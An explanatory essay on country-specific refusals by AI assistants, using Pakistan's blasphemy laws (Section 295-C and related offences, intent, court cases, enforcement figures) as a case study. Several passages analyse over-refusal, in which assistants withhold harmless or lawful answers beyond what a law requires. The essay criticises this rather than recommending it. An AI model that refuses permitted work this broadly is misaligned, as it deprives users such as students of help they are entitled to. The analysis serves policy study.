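# Country-specific refusals in AI assistants: Pakistan's blasphemy law as a test case

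## What a country-specific refusal is, and why Pakistan is a hard case

A country-specific refusal occurs when an AI assistant, because of one country's law, refuses a request from users in that country that it would fulfill for users elsewhere. The issue arises because AI companies offer the same model in most of the world, while laws on what people may write about religion, monarchs or history differ between countries. Pakistan is an extreme case because Section 295-C of its penal code makes defiling the name of the Prophet Muhammad punishable by death.

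Take a student in Lahore who asks an assistant to summarise a critical biography of Muhammad for a university essay. The student is invented, but the request is ordinary. The provider, meaning the company that runs the assistant, could arrange for any of these outcomes:

- A full answer, the same one a student in Toronto would get.
- A partial answer. The assistant might cover the biographer's sources and method, leave out the disputed claims about the Prophet's conduct, and add a refusal notice: a line telling the student that something is missing, and why. Without the notice, the student would take the thinned-out summary for the whole.
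- A refusal of the entire request.
- No service. The provider stays out of Pakistan altogether, and the student loses help with calculus as well as with the biography.

### Refusing on policy and refusing on law

An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of a request. The provider may have trained the model to do so, given it standing instructions, or added a filter, and the user usually cannot tell which. The wording of the refusal often doesn't show the cause. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies refusals, 72% of 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical, with an apology and a statement that the model could not assist. Newer models give reasons more often.

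Those reasons also need careful interpretation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues and sorted the reasons they gave for refusing. These included the text's length, content policy, possible misinformation and legal risk. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in only 5.2%. The paper treats these explanations as language the models learned in training, which seems right. A refusal that cites legal risk may not result from any legal demand, and a provider can present a legal restriction as its own policy.

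Under a safety policy, a provider withholds an answer because it judges that the answer would do harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous in Karachi as in Toronto, so the assistant refuses in both places. When a refusal follows national law, the provider may consider the answer harmless, or even valuable, but withhold it in one country because the state there forbids it. A practical test is whether the assistant would answer the same request from a user in Toronto. If it would, the refusal in Lahore is due to Pakistani law, or to the provider's fear of that law, which may lead it to refuse more than the law requires.

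Providers' own documents blur this line somewhat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes among its goals protecting OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Its top-level rules, which no user or developer can override, are meant partly to stop models from violating laws, but the passage does not specify which country's laws.

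A model can also refuse a question because of the country it is about. An experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) held a request fixed and changed only whether the political activity in it concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the activity concerned China. They would presumably do so for users in Lahore and Toronto alike, whereas a country-specific refusal depends on where the user is.

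### Localisation and the geofence

Companies usually discuss such refusals as part of localisation, which means adapting a model or product to a country's language, customs or law. Most localisation involves no refusals. For example, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula. OpenAI lets localisation change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. It treats legal requirements separately. If one leads the company to omit something, it promises that each response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the content.

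These commitments are hard to reconcile. Omitting the criticism from a summary of a critical biography changes the balance of facts. A notice underneath lets the student know that, and perhaps look elsewhere, but it does not restore the balance.

The promise also covers only products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. If the Lahore student uses a homework app that a local firm has built on OpenAI's model, the app need not show a notice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document in October 2026, so anyone relying on its treatment of local law should check the current wording.

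To apply a refusal in only one country, a provider needs a geofence, a rule that takes effect based on the user's apparent location. TSPA's *Regional Considerations*, a training text from a professional association for people who moderate online services, lists the usual signals of location: the IP address (the network address of the user's connection), GPS data, the country a user has selected, and behaviour such as viewing content mostly associated with one place. None is foolproof. A student in Lahore could avoid the refusal by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. A postgraduate in Manchester could receive the refusal because their account still gives Pakistan as home.

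Companies can avoid country-specific rules by applying the strictest major market's rule everywhere, as many platforms do when they bar children under 13 worldwide because of an American privacy law. TSPA notes that this works where the rule is uncontroversial elsewhere. A worldwide ban on summarising critical biographies of Muhammad would be controversial. Companies can also leave a market. Some local American news sites blocked European readers because rebuilding their sites to comply with EU data protection law would have cost too much.

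### Hosting posts and writing answers

Most of the industry's experience with national speech laws comes from platforms that host other people's posts. When an official objects to a post at a particular web address, the platform can hide it from viewers in one country and leave it up everywhere else, which moderators call view blocking. The platform can also stop users in that country from taking some action, such as posting, which is called user blocking.

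The assistant writes the summary of the biography only when the student asks for it, and only for that student, so the provider has no existing post to hide. It has to describe in advance a whole class of answers to refuse, and any such description will catch questions that nobody had in mind. If the rule against insulting summaries also stops the assistant from telling the student when the biography was published, that is over-refusal, because the rule's purpose gives no reason to withhold the date.

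The provider's position is also weaker than a platform's, because a platform can reply that somebody else wrote the words, while the company behind an assistant supplied the system that composed them. It is very unclear whether a Pakistani court would regard the company, the student or both as the speaker. But a private summary for one reader cannot inflame a crowd unless somebody passes it on, which removes much of the public-order argument for suppressing it.

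An assistant's refusal also affects a different person than a hidden post does. When a platform hides a foreigner's post from viewers in Pakistan, those viewers may never learn of the post, and nothing ties them to it. The student, however, has typed a request that may stay in the account history next to the answer or the refusal.

### How a blasphemy case proceeds

A case typically starts with a complaint, which the police enter in a First Information Report (FIR), the record that opens a criminal case in Pakistan. This can happen within hours of the alleged offence. In a case that reached Justice Kalhoro of the Sindh High Court, the charge concerned remarks in a school classroom at 12:30 p.m., and the complainant lodged the FIR at 10:30 that night.

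The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), the successor to the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency, handles online offences. It already acts on conversations with chatbots. Mahmood (2026), in *Pakistani man arrested over bomb-making queries on AI platform Claude*, reported such an arrest in November, in a case unrelated to blasphemy. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) orders the removal or blocking of online content. A provider could therefore face demands from the PTA about an answer and from the NCCIA about a user.

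Police can arrest without a warrant under almost all of the blasphemy provisions, according to the Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Pakistan Blasphemy Report September 2024* (2024). But only an officer of at least superintendent's rank may investigate a charge under Section 295-C, according to a Sindh High Court order. A court needs the government's authority before it can take up a case under Section 295-A, the lesser offence of outraging religious feelings, but an opinion article in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, points out that legislators never extended this requirement to Section 295-C. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that measures against abuse of the blasphemy laws have gone largely unenforced.

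Most blasphemy offences are non-bailable, meaning that the accused has no automatic right to release after arrest. Section 497 of the procedure code also bars a court from granting bail if there are "reasonable grounds for believing" the accused guilty of an offence that carries death, life imprisonment or ten years in prison, according to *Regressive bail laws* in The News.

In January 2026, for example, Justice Shah (2026) in Karachi refused bail to two men in a case about Instagram messages. The prosecution had a phone, a linked IP address and a forensic report. One man's lawyer argued that his client had spent two and a half years in custody and that the defence had never asked for an adjournment. The judge replied that the passage of time did not automatically entitle anyone to bail when there was enough incriminating material. He added that police need no government permission to register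 an FIR, and that a prosecutor can remedy its absence later.

A sessions court, the main criminal trial court of a district, hears the case. A convicted person can appeal to the provincial High Court, which must also confirm any death sentence, and then to the Supreme Court. The case of the brothers Qaiser and Amoon Ayub, also about material online, took nearly eight years from sentence to final appeal. A trial court sentenced both to death in 2018, and the Lahore High Court upheld the convictions in 2022. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Qaiser's death sentence and acquitted Amoon because the prosecution had not proved that he was personally involved, according to *Christian’s Death Sentence Upheld under Blasphemy Law in Pakistan* (Christian Heritage News, 2026). Qaiser's lawyers have since asked for a review, and a European rights group wants a presidential pardon, according to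 *Pakistan’s Supreme Court upholds Christian’s death sentence for blasphemy* (EWTN News, 2026).

The Supreme Court does overturn convictions in well-known cases. In *Mst. Asia Bibi versus The State etc* (2018), Chief Justice Nisar acquitted a Christian woman four years after the Lahore High Court upheld her death sentence.

The Federal Shariat Court is outside this sequence of appeals. It examines laws and strikes down those it finds contrary to Islam. In 1990 it ruled that life imprisonment was not an acceptable alternative to death under Section 295-C. Trial judges have not always followed the ruling. In the classroom case that went to Justice Kalhoro, the court in Sukkur imposed life imprisonment in 2022. The EUAA reports that Pakistan has not yet executed anyone for blasphemy, though hundreds of people are in prison on such charges. In early 2026 there was reportedly discussion of removing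 the death penalty.

### What makes the case hard

Some countries' speech laws are easier for a provider to handle than Pakistan's. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, for instance, covers a fairly definite kind of statement. Section 295-C is less definite. It lacks the words "deliberate and malicious", which limit Section 295-A, and lawyers dispute what state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. This matters to the student, who wants to report a biographer's criticism without meaning to insult anyone. If intent counts, the summary is probably lawful and a refusal achieves little, but if it doesn't, the summary itself might be the offence.

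Past convictions are a poor guide to which words a provider would have to avoid. Amnesty International describes a man whom a Punjab court sentenced to death in 2009, although the trial evidence never included the exact words he had allegedly spoken. State of mind did decide a recent appeal, but only after the defendants had spent about twenty years in jail. Malik (2026), in *SC acquits mentally unsound blasphemy convicts*, reported that the Supreme Court acquitted the two brothers, who have bipolar disorder, because they had probably been in a manic episode at the time of the alleged offence.

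The death penalty is a reason for a provider to refuse more requests, and also a reason to refuse fewer. To protect the student, a provider might refuse anything close to what a prosecutor could call an insult. But a provider that refuses this broadly is helping to enforce a law under which a person can be sentenced to death for a remark, and is doing so against people who have broken no law.

Pakistan is a hard case mainly because people are in danger as soon as they are accused. *Blind Christian in Pakistan acquitted of blasphemy* (Christian Daily International, 2026) describes a man who spent ten months in prison before a court found the evidence insufficient. *Christian in Pakistan acquitted of blasphemy charge* (Christian Daily International, 2026) reports that another man was in jail from April 2024 until his acquittal in July 2026. Some people never reach a court. In 2014 a mob burned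 a Christian couple alive over a false accusation (*Details given of acquittal in killing of Christian couple in Pakistan*, Christian Daily International, 2026). *On Trial*, a study of how Pakistan applies its blasphemy laws, covers the risks to defence lawyers, trials held inside jails, and the solitary confinement of prisoners.

A provider therefore has to consider both whether a court would convict the student and what an accuser could find on the student's phone. This could be a full summary of the biography or a refusal notice that mentions blasphemy. The notice might be worse, because it records that the student asked for something the provider itself had labeled blasphemy.

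To decide how its assistant should respond to the Lahore student, a provider has to understand the offences, their intent requirements, and how police, courts and crowds enforce them. It also has to work out what the Pakistani state can demand of an AI company and whether that demand is compatible with human rights standards. If some restriction is still justified, the provider must choose where in the system to put it, write the rule, measure what the assistant wrongly refuses because of it, and check whether it puts the user at risk.

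## Reading the offences and their intent requirements

The Penal Code sections that Pakistanis call the blasphemy laws do not use the word "blasphemy". Mahmood and Chishti, in *Blasphemy Law and its interpretation*, define the term broadly, as profane or contemptuous speech, writing or action against God or other things that people hold divine. The Code instead contains narrower offences, each with its own wording on what the accused must have intended. The prison terms below are maximums unless the table gives a range. Most of the sections also allow a fine.

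| Section | Conduct | Words on intent | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 295 | Destroying, damaging or defiling a place of worship or sacred object | Intention to insult a religion, or knowledge that its followers are likely to see an insult | 2 years | 1860 |
| 295-A | Insulting the religion or beliefs of any class of Pakistani citizens, or attempting to | "Deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging religious feelings | 10 years | 1927; current maximum from 1991 |
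| 295-B | Defiling, damaging or desecrating a copy or extract of the Quran, or using it in a derogatory manner or for an unlawful purpose | "Wilfully" | Life imprisonment | 1982 |
| 295-C | Defiling the name of the Prophet Muhammad by words, visible representation, or "any imputation, innuendo, or insinuation, directly or indirectly" | None | Death | 1986; life imprisonment no longer an option since 1991 |
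| 298 | Uttering words through a loudspeaker or other device, or making a sound or gesture that the other person hears or sees | "Deliberate intention" of wounding religious feelings or inciting hatred | 1 to 3 years | 1860; current text from 2017 |
| 298-A | Defiling, in any of the ways that 295-C lists, the name of a wife, relative or companion of the Prophet, or of one of the first caliphs | None | 3 years | 1980 |
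| 298-B | An Ahmadi using certain Islamic titles, calling a place of worship a "masjid", or calling the call to prayer "azan" | None | 3 years | 1984 |
| 298-C | An Ahmadi posing as a Muslim, calling their faith Islam, or preaching it | None | 3 years | 1984 |

The offences from 1860 and 1927 all require an intention, or at least the knowledge that others are likely to feel insulted. The other five date from General Zia-ul-Haq's rule (1977 to 1988). Of these, only 295-B has a comparable word, "wilfully", and the section is worded so loosely that this may not apply to a person who uses a verse "in any derogatory manner".

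Siddique and Hayat (2008), in *Unholy Speech and Holy Laws*, argue that this drafting invites abuse whatever the social conditions. That seems right for 295-C, because a complainant who wants a neighbour jailed has to report some words but need not say why the neighbour spoke them.

### Section 298-A and the online offence

The penalty for Section 298-A is easy to misreport because in 2023 both houses of parliament passed a bill to raise it. The National Assembly passed the bill on 17 January and the Senate on 7 August, according to Soch Fact Check. It would have replaced the three-year maximum with life imprisonment or at least ten years, and made the offence non-bailable. Dawn quoted the proposed wording as "imprisonment for life which shall not be less than 10 years", which is hard to make sense of.

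The bill did not become law. According to Dawn's *President Alvi returns over a dozen bills* (2023), President Arif Alvi sent it back to parliament after the National Assembly had dissolved. The EUAA, citing the Code as amended up to 2025, still lists the penalty as three years.

Section 298-A matters to a provider because it covers much of early Islamic history. Sunni and Shia Muslims disagree about who should have succeeded the Prophet and about the conduct of several of his companions. A student who asks an assistant to explain this dispute is asking about people whose names the section protects. The 2023 bill aggravated the dispute. The Friday Times' *Amendments To Blasphemy Law By Senate Drives Wedge Of Sectarian Differences Deeper* reported that religious scholars and civil rights groups condemned the bill, and that some religious groups complained that parliament had not consulted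 everyone concerned.

The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 has no blasphemy offence, but its hate speech offence overlaps with the Penal Code. It applies to anyone who "prepares or disseminates information" through an information system or device, if the information "advances or is likely to advance" hatred between faiths, sects or races, according to KPCERC's *Hate Speech*, a page on a Khyber Pakhtunkhwa government site. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

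This offence requires no intent either, and it could apply before anyone else has seen the text. A student who has an assistant write something hateful may already have "prepared" it, even if the student keeps it private. A prosecutor might argue that the company prepared it too. But hatred is a narrower idea than defilement, and it is hard to see how a summary of a biographer's sources could advance hatred.

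### Honest criticism and the 1927 law

Section 295-A exists because of a dispute over *Rangila Rasool*, a hostile, anonymous pamphlet that purported to describe real events from Muhammad's life. It circulated in Punjab in 1924. A trial court convicted the publisher, Mahashe Rajpal, under a section of the Indian Penal Code on provocation with intent to cause a riot.

The Punjab High Court acquitted Rajpal in 1927 because the prosecution had not proved that he intended to attack Islam itself. The court added that the riot section was not meant to prevent "all adverse discussions" of a dead religious leader's life and character. Widespread protests followed, and the colonial government responded with Section 295-A.

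According to *On Trial*, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who later founded Pakistan, said in the debate over the new wording that the law should protect historians, people trying to establish the truth, and those engaged in "bona fide and honest criticism of a religion". The phrase "deliberate and malicious" provides much of that protection. Under 295-A, an author whose critical biography offends many readers commits no crime if the aim was to get the history right. The protection is imperfect because a judge can infer malice from harsh wording, but the prosecutor must at least make a case about the author's purpose.

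The student in Lahore who wants a summary of a critical biography of Muhammad is close to the person Jinnah had in mind. If 295-A were the only relevant offence, a provider would have little reason to refuse. But Section 295-C, which parliament added 59 years later, covers criticism of Muhammad without mentioning malice.

### How death became the only penalty

The *Criminal Law (Amendment) Act 1986* (Gazette of Pakistan, 1986), which inserted Section 295-C, received presidential assent on 5 October 1986 and took effect at once. The section let judges choose between death and life imprisonment, with a fine in either case.

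The choice of sentence lasted less than five years. A 1987 petition asked the Federal Shariat Court to find the alternative of life imprisonment contrary to Islam. The court agreed on 30 October 1990, in *Muhammad Ismail Qureshi v. Pakistan*, and ordered the words "or imprisonment for life" deleted by 30 April 1991.

The words allowing life imprisonment lapsed even though Parliament never deleted them. Under Article 203D of the constitution, a provision that the Federal Shariat Court finds repugnant to Islam ceases to have effect on the day the court's decision takes effect. The court repeated this reasoning in a 2013 case. Copies of the Code still print life imprisonment as an option, sometimes with a footnote explaining that it lapsed on 30 April 1991. A company lawyer who reads only the main text will think that a judge can still choose a lesser sentence.

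The Federal Shariat Court recorded that the government's appeal was unsuccessful, while Geo News' *Blasphemy law applies to all prophets* reports that Nawaz Sharif's government withdrew it. Both may be correct, since courts commonly dismiss withdrawn appeals.

A defendant cannot reopen the question in an ordinary criminal appeal, because the constitution reserves the interpretation of Islamic injunctions to the Federal Shariat Court and the special Supreme Court bench that hears appeals from it. Other Supreme Court benches must apply the existing law.

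The fixed penalty also makes the finding on intent more important. For most crimes, a judge who thinks the accused was careless rather than hostile can pass a lighter sentence. Section 295-C allows no lighter sentence, so the accused's state of mind can affect only the verdict.

The 1990 judgment also discussed intention, drawing on the Islamic principle that God judges acts by their intentions. Lawyers cite it as authority that an accidental insult is not an offence, but Parliament has not written that view into the section, so a police officer or trial judge who consults only the Code will not find it.

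### Intent in the courts

There are reasonable arguments both for and against requiring prosecutors to prove intent under 295-C. One argument for requiring it is that Pakistan inherited its criminal law from the British, and courts in that tradition usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, even when the statute doesn't mention one. Another is that the offence includes insinuation, which is hard to do by accident.

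On the other hand, the legislators of 1986 did not copy the words "deliberate and malicious" from two sections earlier in the same chapter, apparently by choice. The term "innuendo" comes from defamation law, where it depends on what people understood by the words, regardless of what the speaker meant.

Siddique and Hayat favour an intent requirement. They argue that intent was vital to the religious offences before Zia's amendments, that judges emphasised it, and that judges departed from precedent when they failed to read the same requirement into the new sections.

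At least one trial judge has added intent wording to a charge under 295-C, which contains none. In a case from Talagang, in Punjab, over remarks made in July 2009, the charge accused a man of defiling the Prophet's name "with the deliberate and malicious intention", according to the text on Pakistan Case Law, an online collection of judgments. The phrase comes from 295-A, under which the judge also charged him. A defence lawyer can fairly demand proof of malice when a 295-C charge includes this phrase, but other judges are free to leave it out.

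Asia Bibi's acquittal, the best known, did not settle the question of intent. Liaquat Ali Khan and Jasmine Abou-Kassem wrote in a legal commentary in Dawn that a trial court had convicted her for allegedly professing that Muhammad is not a prophet as Abraham, Moses and Jesus are. Any Christian might hold that belief. They pointed out that a Muslim commits no offence by denying that Jesus is the son of God, and asked the high courts to confine 295-C to malicious attacks. They based their argument partly on the constitution's then-new due process clause and partly on the Quranic preference for repentance and forgiveness. Section 295-C makes no allowance for a person who apologises.

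Nisar acquitted Asia Bibi in 2018 because the evidence against her was weak. The acquittal saved her life, but it did not establish which words would have been criminal if the prosecution had proved its account. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to someone who admits to writing a sincere but unwelcome sentence about Muhammad.

### The acquittal of November 2026

The Supreme Court decided the case of the two brothers with bipolar disorder, Umar Draz and Liaqat Ali, on 7 November 2026. Their words were hardly in dispute. According to the complaint, as reported in *Siblings acquitted in blasphemy case after 20 years* (Iqbal, 2026), Draz had affirmed in his divorce papers that he had left Islam. A document by his brother, also allegedly blasphemous, came to light during the return of the former wife's dowry. When the complainant and witnesses confronted them in March 2006, both brothers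 confirmed what they had written and offered to repeat it before any forum.

There was very clear evidence that the accused meant to publish their opinions, so their lawyer argued only that mental illness had left them without *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires.

In 2007 a three-member medical board with a single psychiatrist found both men sane. An eight-member board diagnosed bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms in 2023, and a nine-member board again diagnosed bipolar disorder in 2025. The Supreme Court gave more weight to the later boards, which included senior professors of psychiatry.

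A diagnosis in 2025 does not prove that someone was ill in 2006, particularly since bipolar disorder comes in episodes with symptom-free intervals. According to Malik, the judges reasoned that the illness has a strong genetic component and that both brothers had it, which suggested that it predated the events. They found that this, together with the probable manic episode, was enough to give the brothers the benefit of the doubt.

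Justice Shakeel Ahmad agreed with the acquittal but wrote that a psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself satisfy Section 84 of the Penal Code, the insanity defence. The defence requires that, at the time of the act, the accused was incapable of knowing its nature, or of knowing that it was wrong or contrary to law.

The insanity defence is available for any crime in the Code, so the ruling does not add an intent requirement to 295-C. It confirms that people who cannot understand what they are doing are not guilty. The student in Lahore understands what a book summary is and needs to know whether a sane person who means no insult can commit the offence. The Supreme Court had no reason to address that question in November.

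### Offences that depend on the speaker

Sections 298-B and 298-C apply only to members of "the Quadiani group or the Lahori group", the Code's names for the two branches of the Ahmadi movement. Ahmadis follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded the movement in Punjab in 1889. They consider themselves Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution has classed them as non-Muslims since 1974.

Section 298-B restricts the religious terms Ahmadis may use. They may not use titles such as "Ameer-ul-Mumineen" (commander of the faithful) for anyone except a caliph or companion of the Prophet, or "Ummul-Mumineen" (mother of the believers) for anyone except the Prophet's wives. They also may not call their place of worship a "masjid", the ordinary word for a mosque, or recite the Muslim call to prayer.

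Section 298-C is much broader. It covers an Ahmadi who "directly or indirectly" poses as a Muslim, calls the Ahmadi faith Islam, or invites others to accept it. Its final clause covers any Ahmadi who "in any manner whatsoever outrages the religious feelings of Muslims", which makes the offence depend on how other people react. The Federal Shariat Court upheld these restrictions in 1985, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1993.

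A Sunni in Lahore can lawfully post a notice for Friday prayers at "our masjid", but an Ahmadi who puts the same notice on the door could go to prison for three years. If each asks an assistant to write the notice, a filter that examines only the text cannot distinguish the two requests, and a geofence does not help because both users are in Lahore.

To apply these sections, an assistant would have to ask users about their religion or guess it from earlier conversations. It would then be refusing people because of their faith. It would also create a record identifying them as Ahmadis, which could endanger them more than the notice.

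Neither a Sunni student who asks what Ahmadis believe nor the assistant is an Ahmadi posing as a Muslim. An encyclopaedic answer explaining that Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims, and that the Pakistani state disagrees, falls outside both sections, so a provider that refused to give it would be enforcing a ban the sections do not contain.

### Amendments and proposals

In 2017 parliament rewrote Section 298 and raised its maximum sentence from one year to three, as Dawn reported. The same law increased the penalty under Section 182 for giving police false information. Someone who falsely accuses another person of a capital crime can now receive up to seven years, up from six months.

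The false-accusation offence appears to offer some protection to people accused under section 295-C. To convict a false accuser, a prosecutor must prove that the accuser knew or believed the information to be false, and intended the authorities to act on it or knew that they were likely to. Section 295-C has no equivalent intent requirement to protect the person accused.

Parliament has recently shown that it will reduce the death penalty for some crimes. A bill the Senate passed in 2025 replaced death with life imprisonment for harbouring hijackers and for publicly stripping a woman, according to Dawn. It was meant to meet the terms of GSP+, a European Union trade scheme that requires Pakistan to limit capital punishment to the most serious crimes. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Criminal Laws (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) records presidential assent on 29 August. The bill did not deal with 295-C.

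On 16 October 2025 the law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, said that the government would introduce "procedural safeguards" against false blasphemy accusations, including fair investigations (Christian Today, *Pakistan moves toward reforming blasphemy laws amid crackdown on hardline party*). A week later the federal government approved a ban on Tehreek-i-Labbaik Pakistan, a party that began as a movement in support of the blasphemy laws. The ban may have made reform less risky for politicians. By early 2026 there were also reports of discussions about abolishing the death penalty for blasphemy.

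Neither proposal appears to have become law, and the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence for blasphemy as recently as October 2026.

Procedural safeguards would affect how the police handle a complaint, and abolishing the death penalty would reduce the punishment. Both reforms would matter a great deal to anyone accused, but they would do little to help a provider write a rule, because the definition of the offence would stay the same.

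### What a provider can take from the texts

Suppose the assistant's summary for the student contains this sentence: "Historians disagree about how reliable the earliest biographies of Muhammad are, because their authors wrote more than a century after his death." The table compares this neutral report of an academic debate with the elements of Section 295-C.

| Element | Applied to the sentence | Settled by the section? |
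|---|---|---|
| A person ("whoever") | The student asked for it and the company's system composed it | No |
| Words, spoken or written | It is written | Yes |
| About the Prophet Muhammad | It names him, though its subject is his biographers | Partly |
| "Defiles" his sacred name | It questions the sources and does not mention his character | No, because the section has no definition |
| Direct or indirect insinuation | A hostile reader might detect a hint that believers rely on invented stories | No |
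| State of mind | The aim is to describe a debate | No, because the section does not mention intent |
| An audience | Only the student reads it | Yes; the section does not require one |

Section 295-C also has no exception for scholarship. By contrast, Section 292 of the Code, on obscene books, exempts material that people keep or use in good faith for religious purposes.

An appeal court would be unlikely to uphold a conviction for this sentence. A judge would probably find that doubting a biographer is not the same as defiling the Prophet. But a provider cannot derive this prediction about judges from the statute.

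Other parts of the chapter are easier to turn into rules. Section 295-A supports a fairly clear rule that the assistant should not write material evidently meant to enrage Pakistani Christians, Hindus or Muslims by insulting their religion. Many providers' policies against hateful content would already cover most such requests in every country. Section 295-B concerns copies and extracts of the Quran, so it gives no reason to refuse to translate or explain a verse. Section 298-A identifies the kinds of people it protects, although it does not list the Prophet's companions, who number in the thousands.

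For 295-C, a provider would have to decide for itself what "defiles" means, whether the writer's purpose counts, and whether scholarship is exempt. It could refuse only requests for deliberate insults, in which case the student would get the summary. Jinnah's distinction and the 1990 court's discussion of intention would support that reading, but a trial judge might not agree. Or the provider could refuse anything a hostile complainant might call an indirect insinuation. It would then have to leave out the sentence about the biographers, along with much of the academic history of early Islam.

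In either case the company would be deciding what to withhold, and it should avoid attributing that decision to Pakistan's parliament or courts. If the company withheld the sentence about the biographers and told the student that Pakistani law prohibits it, the company would be presenting its own guess as settled law.

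## Reading the enforcement record

Pakistan has never executed anyone for blasphemy, but mobs and lone attackers have killed roughly a hundred people over accusations since 1990. Because many of the accusations appear to be false, the cases are a poor guide for a provider that cannot tell from the Penal Code which words are criminal. But they show fairly well how people come to be accused online.

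### Why the counts disagree

Many of the figures come from two bodies with similar names. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan (HRCP) is an independent group. The National Commission for Human Rights (2024) is a state body with the legal power to visit any jail, and its staff interviewed hundreds of prisoners for an inquiry into blasphemy arrests.

The Reuters report *As Pakistan's army chief turns on hardline Islamist groups, blasphemy cases plummet* (Shahzad, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) relied on the HRCP for information on new cases. *Majority of blasphemy cases in Pakistan ‘fabricated,’ officials say* (Christian Daily International, 2026) covered what police and provincial officials told a Senate human rights committee on 8 July 2026. *Families of online honey-trapping victims demand inquiry commission* (Ahsan, 2026) reported on a press conference where prisoners' families quoted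 the European Commission. Avenel wrote *Pakistan* (2026) for the ECLJ, a European advocacy group that campaigns against the death sentences.

| Figure | What it counts | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Registered cases | 2026, to early August | HRCP, in Shahzad and colleagues |
| 333 | Registered cases in four provinces | Five years to mid-2026 | Officials, in Christian Daily International |
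| 767 | People in prison | 25 July 2024 | National Commission for Human Rights |
| Over 750 | People in prison | October 2024 | HRCP, in Dawn |
| Over 300 | Falsely accused people still in prison | April 2026 | European Commission, in Ahsan |
| About 40 | People on death row | 2026 | Avenel |
| 89 | People killed by mobs or individuals | Up to October 2024 | National Commission for Human Rights |
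| About 90 | Lynchings | Since 1990 | Shahzad and colleagues |

The two case counts are more consistent than they seem. According to Reuters, 13 cases is about a third of the usual number, which implies about 39 in the same months of a normal year, or 67 in a full year. The 333 cases over five years also average about 67 a year.

Neither count fits the prison figures. In July 2024 Punjab's jails alone held 581 people on blasphemy charges, more than all the cases the four provinces reported for five years. This is partly because one complaint can name many people. In Karachi the National Commission met eleven prisoners who were all in jail under a single FIR. But the main reason is probably that the provinces reported only their own police cases, while the FIA, a federal agency, brought most of the online ones. The FIA had arrested 222 of the 331 prisoners on the National Commission's list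 of November 2023. The HRCP's 13 cases may have the same gap, so a provider that uses that number to measure online prosecutions may undercount them.

The total of 333 does not match the provincial figures, which add up to about 360. The provincial figures also count different things. Punjab's 116 cases are all under Section 295-C, while Sindh reported 29 under that section, dating only from 2023, and 96 under the section on the Quran.

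According to media reports, the officials described most of the 333 cases as fabricated. In the admissions that Christian Daily International reports in detail, they said only that personal vendettas and family disputes are often behind complaints, and that many investigations find no evidence. Yet Sindh's authorities filed charge sheets, which send a case to trial, in 91 of their 125 cases. Either Sindh's cases were stronger than the media reports suggest, or prosecutors there took weak cases to court. The many later acquittals make the second explanation believable.

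Some of the confusion comes from prisoner counts being repeated as case counts. The National Commission's table lists 11 prisoners for 2020, 9 for 2021, 64 for 2022, 213 for 2023 and 475 for February 2024. Human Rights Watch's *A Conspiracy to Grab the Land*, published in 2025, cites this table but presents the numbers as cases, with "at least 475" registered in 2024. The mistake is easy to make because the National Commission itself calls them cases in one passage.

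The early figures look low even if they count only prisoners. The Ayub brothers, the two brothers with bipolar disorder, the lecturer Junaid Hafeez and the pastor Zafar Bhatti were all in custody in 2020, and they would make up six of the eleven. Those figures may cover only people jailed during the year. The rise to 767 is too large for a change of definition to explain all of it, but the figures aren't reliable enough to show an exact seventyfold increase.

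Even reports of a single parliamentary session can give two totals. In 2023 Dawn reported that a Senate committee had heard of 215 arrests, but the regional figures in the article add up to 179. *179 people behind bars across Pakistan on blasphemy charges*, another Dawn article apparently about the same session, gives the lower total and lists 17 convicted prisoners separately.

Counts of killings vary with the starting year and the kinds of killing included. The National Commission's figure includes people killed by a lone gunman, but a count of lynchings perhaps would not. The Centre for Social Justice, a research group in Lahore, counted 104 killings from 1994 to 2024. It also keeps the longest tally of accusations, which The Christian Post's *Watchdog reports record number of blasphemy cases in Pakistan* puts at 2,793 people accused between 1987 and 2024.

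### How an online case is made

The typical defendant in an online case is a young Muslim man. Of the 331 prisoners on the National Commission's 2023 list, 320 were Muslims, and ages ranged from 17 to 33. Non-Muslims made up about 3% of the list, close to their share of the population. Their share was higher in provincial police cases. In Punjab's 116 cases under 295-C, 14% of the accused belonged to religious minorities and 56% were Muslims. The published figures do not account for the remaining 30%.

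The National Commission interviewed 93 of the prisoners in depth. Their accounts, from jails in several cities, describe much the same sequence:

1. A stranger using a woman's name contacts the man on Facebook or WhatsApp, often from a Spanish number. Of the 93, 83 described such a contact.
2. She adds him to a group that circulates pornography and blasphemous images. Prisoners pointed out that a Facebook user can end up in a group without being told.
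3. She asks him to share one of the images, which puts it in his sent messages. 87 men reported such a request.
4. She proposes a meeting and offers him a job, a relationship or help with emigrating.
5. Several men seize him at the meeting place and take his phone. In 31 cases these were private individuals, who often drove the prisoner to private premises before handing him over to the FIA.
6. A member of the same private network files a complaint and supplies screenshots. The FIA registers an FIR, sometimes with the names of other men he has never met.

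The same complainants appeared in many cases. National Commission staff examined 30 cases at Adiala jail in Rawalpindi and found that some of the complainants had also brought cases in other provinces. Prisoners in Karachi described the same four or five women, with the same names and phone numbers.

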